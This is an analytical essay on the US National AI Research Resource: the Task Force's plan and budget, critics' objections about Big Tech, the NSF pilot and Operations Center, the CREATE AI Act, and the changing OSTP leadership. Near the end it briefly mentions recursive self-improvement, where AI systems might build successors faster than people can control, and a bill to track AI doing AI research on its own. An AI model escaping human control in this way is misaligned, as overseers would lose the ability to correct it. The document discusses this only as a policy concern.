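The NAIRR Task Force divided the work into four phases. In the first, Congress would pass a law and provide the money, and the agencies would choose the Operating Entity within a year. The Operating Entity would then hire staff, write the rules and sign up the first suppliers. Researchers would get access no later than 21 months after the start, and the facility would reach full operation by the fourth year. The Task Force also suggested a pilot on existing machines so that some researchers could start sooner.

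The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would go to the suppliers, in rounds of $750 million every two years so that the equipment stayed current. The Operating Entity would cost $370 million and outside evaluation $30 million. The Task Force based these figures on one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021, which had served about 19,000 users and fallen well short of demand. It then allowed for growth in the field's demand for computing, which was rising fast and could only be estimated.

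Under the plan, the facility at full capacity would have provided 140 to 180 million hours a year on machines with four graphics processors each. That would have been enough to give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each, or to give 75,000 people the same allowance and let up to 120 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3. Many more academics could have worked with large models, but even as planned, the facility would not have let all of them work at the frontier.

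### The dispute over commercial cloud providers

In their response of 1 October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society asked the Task Force to reconsider the whole idea. They argued that in the short to medium term the government could only rent the necessary computing from the companies whose dominance it wanted to reduce, so public money would pay for those companies to expand. The companies also supply the software and tools that shape how people do AI research, so academics would become more dependent on them, and regulators would find them harder to control. Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

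The two institutes cited the plan's advocates to support this. John Etchemendy, then a director of Stanford HAI, had told *Science* that building something like a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. Eric Schmidt's national security commission had also wanted to avoid the cost of a government data centre.

The institutes' other main objection was that giving more people access to AI does not make anyone answerable for what AI does, which would be true even if the government owned every machine. They argued that rules on access would do little about later uses, because a company could repurpose a model that academics had trained. They also thought the plan defined AI research too narrowly, leaving out lawyers, historians and community groups who study AI's effects without large computers. They wanted the money to go to scholarships,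 neglected fields and public consultation instead, and said the project should pause until someone had worked out how to share government data safely.

They also objected to the talk of China. In their view, technology executives and former security officials were promoting a "tech cold war" because it made regulation of American companies look unpatriotic. Lander's launch statement contained little they could object to on this point, but in its final report the NAIRR Task Force wrote that "American dominance is currently threatened" and cited China's lead in AI journal citations and patent applications. On this evidence, the project's language of rivalry became more explicit after Lander left.

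Supporters mainly cited the need for basic research. Ho and colleagues argued that companies concentrate on what they can sell soon, so the public should pay for work that may take decades to become useful. They also thought a broader group of researchers would be better able to examine commercial AI for bias and other faults. They compared the project to the Human Genome Project, which Lander helped lead, though his launch statement doesn't make the comparison.

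They disagreed with AI Now about whether a public alternative was possible, because the government had been paying for supercomputers at universities and national laboratories for decades. Ho and colleagues also collected evidence that owning computers is cheaper than renting them. Over five years, Purdue University's own cluster cost a little over a third as much as Amazon's cloud. Virginia Tech's cost about $15.5 million, against an estimated $136.3 million for the same work on Amazon. But owning saves money only if the machines are busy nearly all the time, and the commercial services are quicker to start and often easier to use. The Stanford group therefore recommended renting first while testing a publicly owned system. *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, which Cary wrote for a Georgetown University think tank, also favoured renting, through an NSF programme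 called CloudBank that gives researchers credits with commercial providers.

Stanford had lobbied for the law that created the Task Force, and HAI received money and computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ho and colleagues disclosed this and said that no donor had influenced their work. Their cost comparison, at least, goes against the donors' interests. They also conceded much of AI Now's second objection, writing that the facility would not break up the concentration of power in the industry and was "neither a tool of antitrust nor a certification body for ethical algorithms".

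The final design partly met the first objection. The NAIRR Task Force proposed at least 18 suppliers and a limit of $200 million on any one award, so no single company could take most of the money. If commercial computing costs several times as much as owned computing, the budget would probably also require most of the capacity to come from public machines. Dividing the suppliers' $375 million a year by the planned hours gives between $2 and $3 an hour for a four-processor machine, even if none of the money goes on data or training. But the Task Force set no limit on the total share that could go to large technology companies, and its draft bill would have required the facility to include commercial cloud services as well as at least one supercomputer.

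The plan did less about accountability. Task Force members had heard from critics, including danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, who spoke at the December 2021 meeting, and Kate Crawford of AI Now, whom they consulted. The ethics board, the public register and a provision in the draft bill for auditing research would all have made the facility more open to scrutiny, and advocacy groups could have used the facility to study AI's effects. But the plan provided little oversight of models after they left the facility, and it could not cover systems that companies built on their own computers. Overseeing those would have required regulation, which Congress had not asked the Task Force to design.

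AI Now was right that access is no substitute for such rules, but it exaggerated in saying there was no plausible public alternative to the large companies. The Task Force's answers did not end the disagreement. In April 2024, Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* described Sarah Myers West, who had signed the 2021 response and by then helped to lead AI Now, as still sceptical of the project's goals.

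## The office and the research resource after Lander, 2022 to 2026

Biden nominated Arati Prabhakar to succeed Lander in June 2022. An applied physicist and former venture capitalist, she had run the National Institute of Standards and Technology and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Her written opening statement for the Senate, like Lander's, never mentions AI. Her list of the country's challenges begins with "geopolitical and economic competition", which Lander had placed after pandemics and the climate in his first-day letter.

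At Arati Prabhakar's hearing on 20 July, senators wanted OSTP to bring order to the government's technology priorities. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who introduced her, complained that China had laid out which technologies it meant to dominate, while the United States had separate lists from the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, the Commerce Department and OSTP. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Dr. Arati Prabhakar* (2024), he says that OSTP, "when properly led", may be the only place that can look across all of them. The lists probably did not differ on AI, which had come first in the research memo Lander signed in 2021. Warner also said that his quarrel was with the Communist Party and not with Chinese people, a distinction Lander had drawn in his work on research security.

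In the answers FedScoop reported in *Lawmakers urge incoming White House science chief to streamline agencies' tech priorities*, Prabhakar said she would respect the agencies' different missions and "knit them together", but she did not promise a single list of priorities. She also thought fundamental research should stay open despite the competition with China, but not product development or applied work.

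Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, expected a new law to compel action on the issue. The bill grew out of the Endless Frontier Act, over which Mike Lee had challenged Lander, and would have required the OSTP director to set up a working group on AI and other key technologies. Congress passed the package later that month as the CHIPS and Science Act, five months after Lander left.

### From pilot to operations centre

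Congress did not pass the law or provide the money the Task Force had asked for, so the government took up the Task Force's fallback suggestion, a pilot on existing machines. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the pilot, and NSF launched it in January 2024. Axios (2024) reported that it would last two years and offer researchers computing power, data, software and training.

Other agencies joined NSF in the pilot, as did companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. By autumn 2025, it had 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners and had served more than 400 research teams, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later NSF put the total at over 800 projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. These figures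 cover slightly different things, but the pilot seems to have roughly doubled in its third year.

It was still small compared with the plan, which had allowed for as many as 150,000 users. The number of projects is also a poor measure of how much computing each one received, because a class with a few cloud credits and a laboratory with weeks on a supercomputer can each count as one project.

NSF was slow to arrange a successor to the pilot. It issued its call for an operator, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), on 2 September 2025, with full proposals due by 4 February 2026. The pilot had been due to expire in January, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026), so NSF had to keep it running while choosing an operator.

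On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the new Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single website for users, coordinate the suppliers, train researchers and take over the parts of the pilot worth keeping. This is close to the job the Task Force had given its Operating Entity. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, and Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, had both served on the Task Force. Both institutions have run large academic computers for decades and would have been strong candidates without those ties.

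NSF awarded San Diego $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The Task Force had budgeted nearly nine times as much per year for the Operating Entity, $370 million over six years or about $62 million a year, plus $2.25 billion for suppliers of computing, data and training. Bruch describes the San Diego award as paying for organisation, services and coordination, so most of the computing will have to come from elsewhere.

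Some of it will come from other NSF projects. The Texas centre is to run a large new NSF computing facility, and in August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs. NSF is also putting $75 million into open AI models for science that the Allen Institute for AI will build. Nvidia is adding $77 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing.

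The AI Now Institute had feared that public money would flow to the large technology companies. In the Allen Institute project, at least, Nvidia is contributing more than the government, which weakens that objection but strengthens AI Now's other worry, that researchers would depend on these companies. A company that donates computing can choose what to give and when to stop, and academics who rely on it may find it harder to study that company critically.

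NSF has also become a less secure home for the project. Government Executive reports that from April 2025 NSF terminated many grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on deepfake detection and other AI topics. At a House hearing in January 2026, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who once worked at OSTP, said that NSF had lost over a third of its staff.

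### A bill with few opponents

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, first introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the research resource permanent. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, but Congress did not pass it before the session ended. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, later said it had been "ready for the finish line". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, reintroduced it in March 2025, and the committee approved it by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) listed 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, and no action after the committee's vote.

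Obernolte argued for the bill on the grounds that, as AI needs more computing, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Other supporters have cited competition with China. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told the committee in 2025 that "we simply cannot compete against China" without the resource, according to NYU Tandon's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*.

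The bill has probably been delayed because House leaders had little reason to hurry without a deadline, and because its sponsors have also put the idea into larger, more contentious packages. Given the support for the resource, opposition to it is a less likely cause. In April 2026 Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, combined over 20 AI proposals, including some on research infrastructure, in a bill that the House referred to seven committees. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would combine the research resource with a measure overriding many state AI laws. AIP notes that Congress dropped similar measures twice in 2025 after members of both parties objected.

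The committee's version of the CREATE AI Act is also much more limited than the Task Force's plan. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), NSF would have to establish the resource only if its director judges the pilot a success. Users would get some access free and could pay for more. The bill keeps training on privacy and civil rights and directs NSF to review datasets and other resources for problems in those areas, but it leaves out the Task Force's ethics board. It also names no sum of money, although at the same session the committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, a sum Obernolte called "insufficient". Even if the CREATE AI Act passes, its supporters will have to win the money from Congress separately.

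The research resource has survived a change of party in the White House. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended building on the pilot's partnerships with technology companies and laying the foundations for a lasting facility. The recommendation appears in the plan's discussion of open-source and open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. Lander had presented the resource in 2021 as a way to open opportunities for talented people across the country. The plan's purpose is compatible with his, but it puts more emphasis on the kind of model researchers use than on who does the research.

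### What the full budget would have bought

The Task Force's $2.6 billion over six years comes to about $433 million a year. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia takes in the whole six-year budget in about two days, and its annual sales are about a thousand times the Task Force's annual figure. Nvidia's sales are only a rough guide to private spending on AI, because governments buy its chips too and the figure leaves out buildings, electricity and rival chips, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

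A facility of that size could still have helped universities a lot. The same budget would now buy more computing than when the Task Force planned for teams working at the scale of GPT-3. Academics could train medium-sized models from scratch, repeat published experiments and, where they had access to commercial products, check claims about their bias or accuracy.

Some safety research would benefit as well. The Action Plan asks NSF and other agencies to prioritize research on how AI systems work inside (interpretability) and on methods for keeping them under human control. Researchers can do much of this work on open-weight models, because they need access to a model's parameters more than an enormous computer.

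No university could train a model that competes with the leading companies' models on such a budget. More computing power would also not let academics look inside a company's unreleased or closed model. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, outsiders will need the companies' permission, or a law, to study it properly. The resource would therefore only partly address Obernolte's worry about closed doors. It would keep serious AI research going in universities, but the research that most needs outside scrutiny could stay inside the companies.

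### Kratsios and China

Michael Kratsios, who became OSTP director in March 2025, talks about AI far more than Lander did, and in different terms. He and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote the Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. On 14 January 2026, Kratsios told a House subcommittee that the United States had a window in which to make "the American AI stack the dominant stack globally", meaning its chips, models and applications (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). He thought the country had a clear lead but that "the Chinese are running ahead just as fast".

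Lander had also spoken of winning, but Kratsios applies the word directly to AI and has a different view of what winning requires. Lander and other officials of his time wanted democracies to respond to authoritarian uses of technology by cooperating with one another. Kratsios wants allies to buy American AI, and he told the subcommittee that the administration continues to "push back against global AI governance" at the United Nations and elsewhere.

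Lander and Kratsios differ most on foreign students and researchers. Lander had treated foreign talent as the country's great advantage. When Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked about the 250,000 Chinese students in the country, Kratsios replied that federal research money should go to American scientists and students. Another Republican, Daniel Webster of Florida, asked whether it had been damaging to end the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against espionage in research. "It certainly was damaging," Kratsios said. Critics had accused the programme of singling out scientists of Chinese descent, which Lander had said officials must never do. Both directors wanted to stop China from improperly acquiring American research, and they disagreed mainly about the harm that preventive measures might do.

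Kratsios's policy is less uniformly hostile to China than his language. At the same hearing he defended a new rule that lets Nvidia sell China one of its older advanced chips, the H200, up to half the volume it sells to American customers. Nvidia still cannot sell China its best chips. Zoe Lofgren used Lander's old contrast between American free enterprise and Chinese state direction against the administration. She pointed out that the US government now owned nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and asked how this differed from China's state capitalism.

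Fairness, Lander's own theme in AI, has fared worst. The Action Plan recommends removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, a guide that Congress ordered in the National AI Initiative Act. Kratsios told the subcommittee that the aim was to take politics out of technical standards.

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, also asked Kratsios about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, perhaps faster than people can control. The topic does not appear in the public record of Lander's tenure. Kratsios said that the government should fund researchers who work on the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. A shared research facility would be one way to provide that support, though its users would face the limits on access to company models. In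 June, at Whitesides's suggestion, the House Science Committee amended a separate bill to require the Commerce Department's testing centre to track AI that does AI research on its own.

### Renewing the Act

The subcommittee had called Kratsios partly to help it prepare a renewal of the National AI Initiative Act. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, said that the Trump administration's plans closely matched the committee's work, including the Act. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a group that usually argues for lower public spending, supported renewal in a letter for the hearing, *Written Submission for the Record* (2026). It said that work such as AI evaluation relied heavily on White House coordination and needed a durable basis in law. Obernolte made a similar point about the testing centre, which the Trump administration had renamed and reorganised.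 He called it unhealthy for each new administration to start over.

This concern applies to the Initiative Office too. The Task Force had wanted the office's director to chair the committee overseeing the research resource. The 2026 CREATE AI Act gives that oversight to the head of NSF, who would set up the resource together with the interagency committee that Lander once co-chaired. The hearing paper describes coordination of the national AI programme as the job of OSTP as a whole, without mentioning the Initiative Office. Kratsios likewise called OSTP the "hub" and said it brings agencies together through the National Science and Technology Council, which OSTP was using long before the Act. Coordination has clearly continued, but lawmakers and Kratsios now seem to expect it from OSTP itself more than from the separate office Congress created in 2021.

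On 25 June 2026 the committee approved ten separate AI and data centre bills, including the CREATE AI Act, which would add the research resource to the 2021 Act as a new title.
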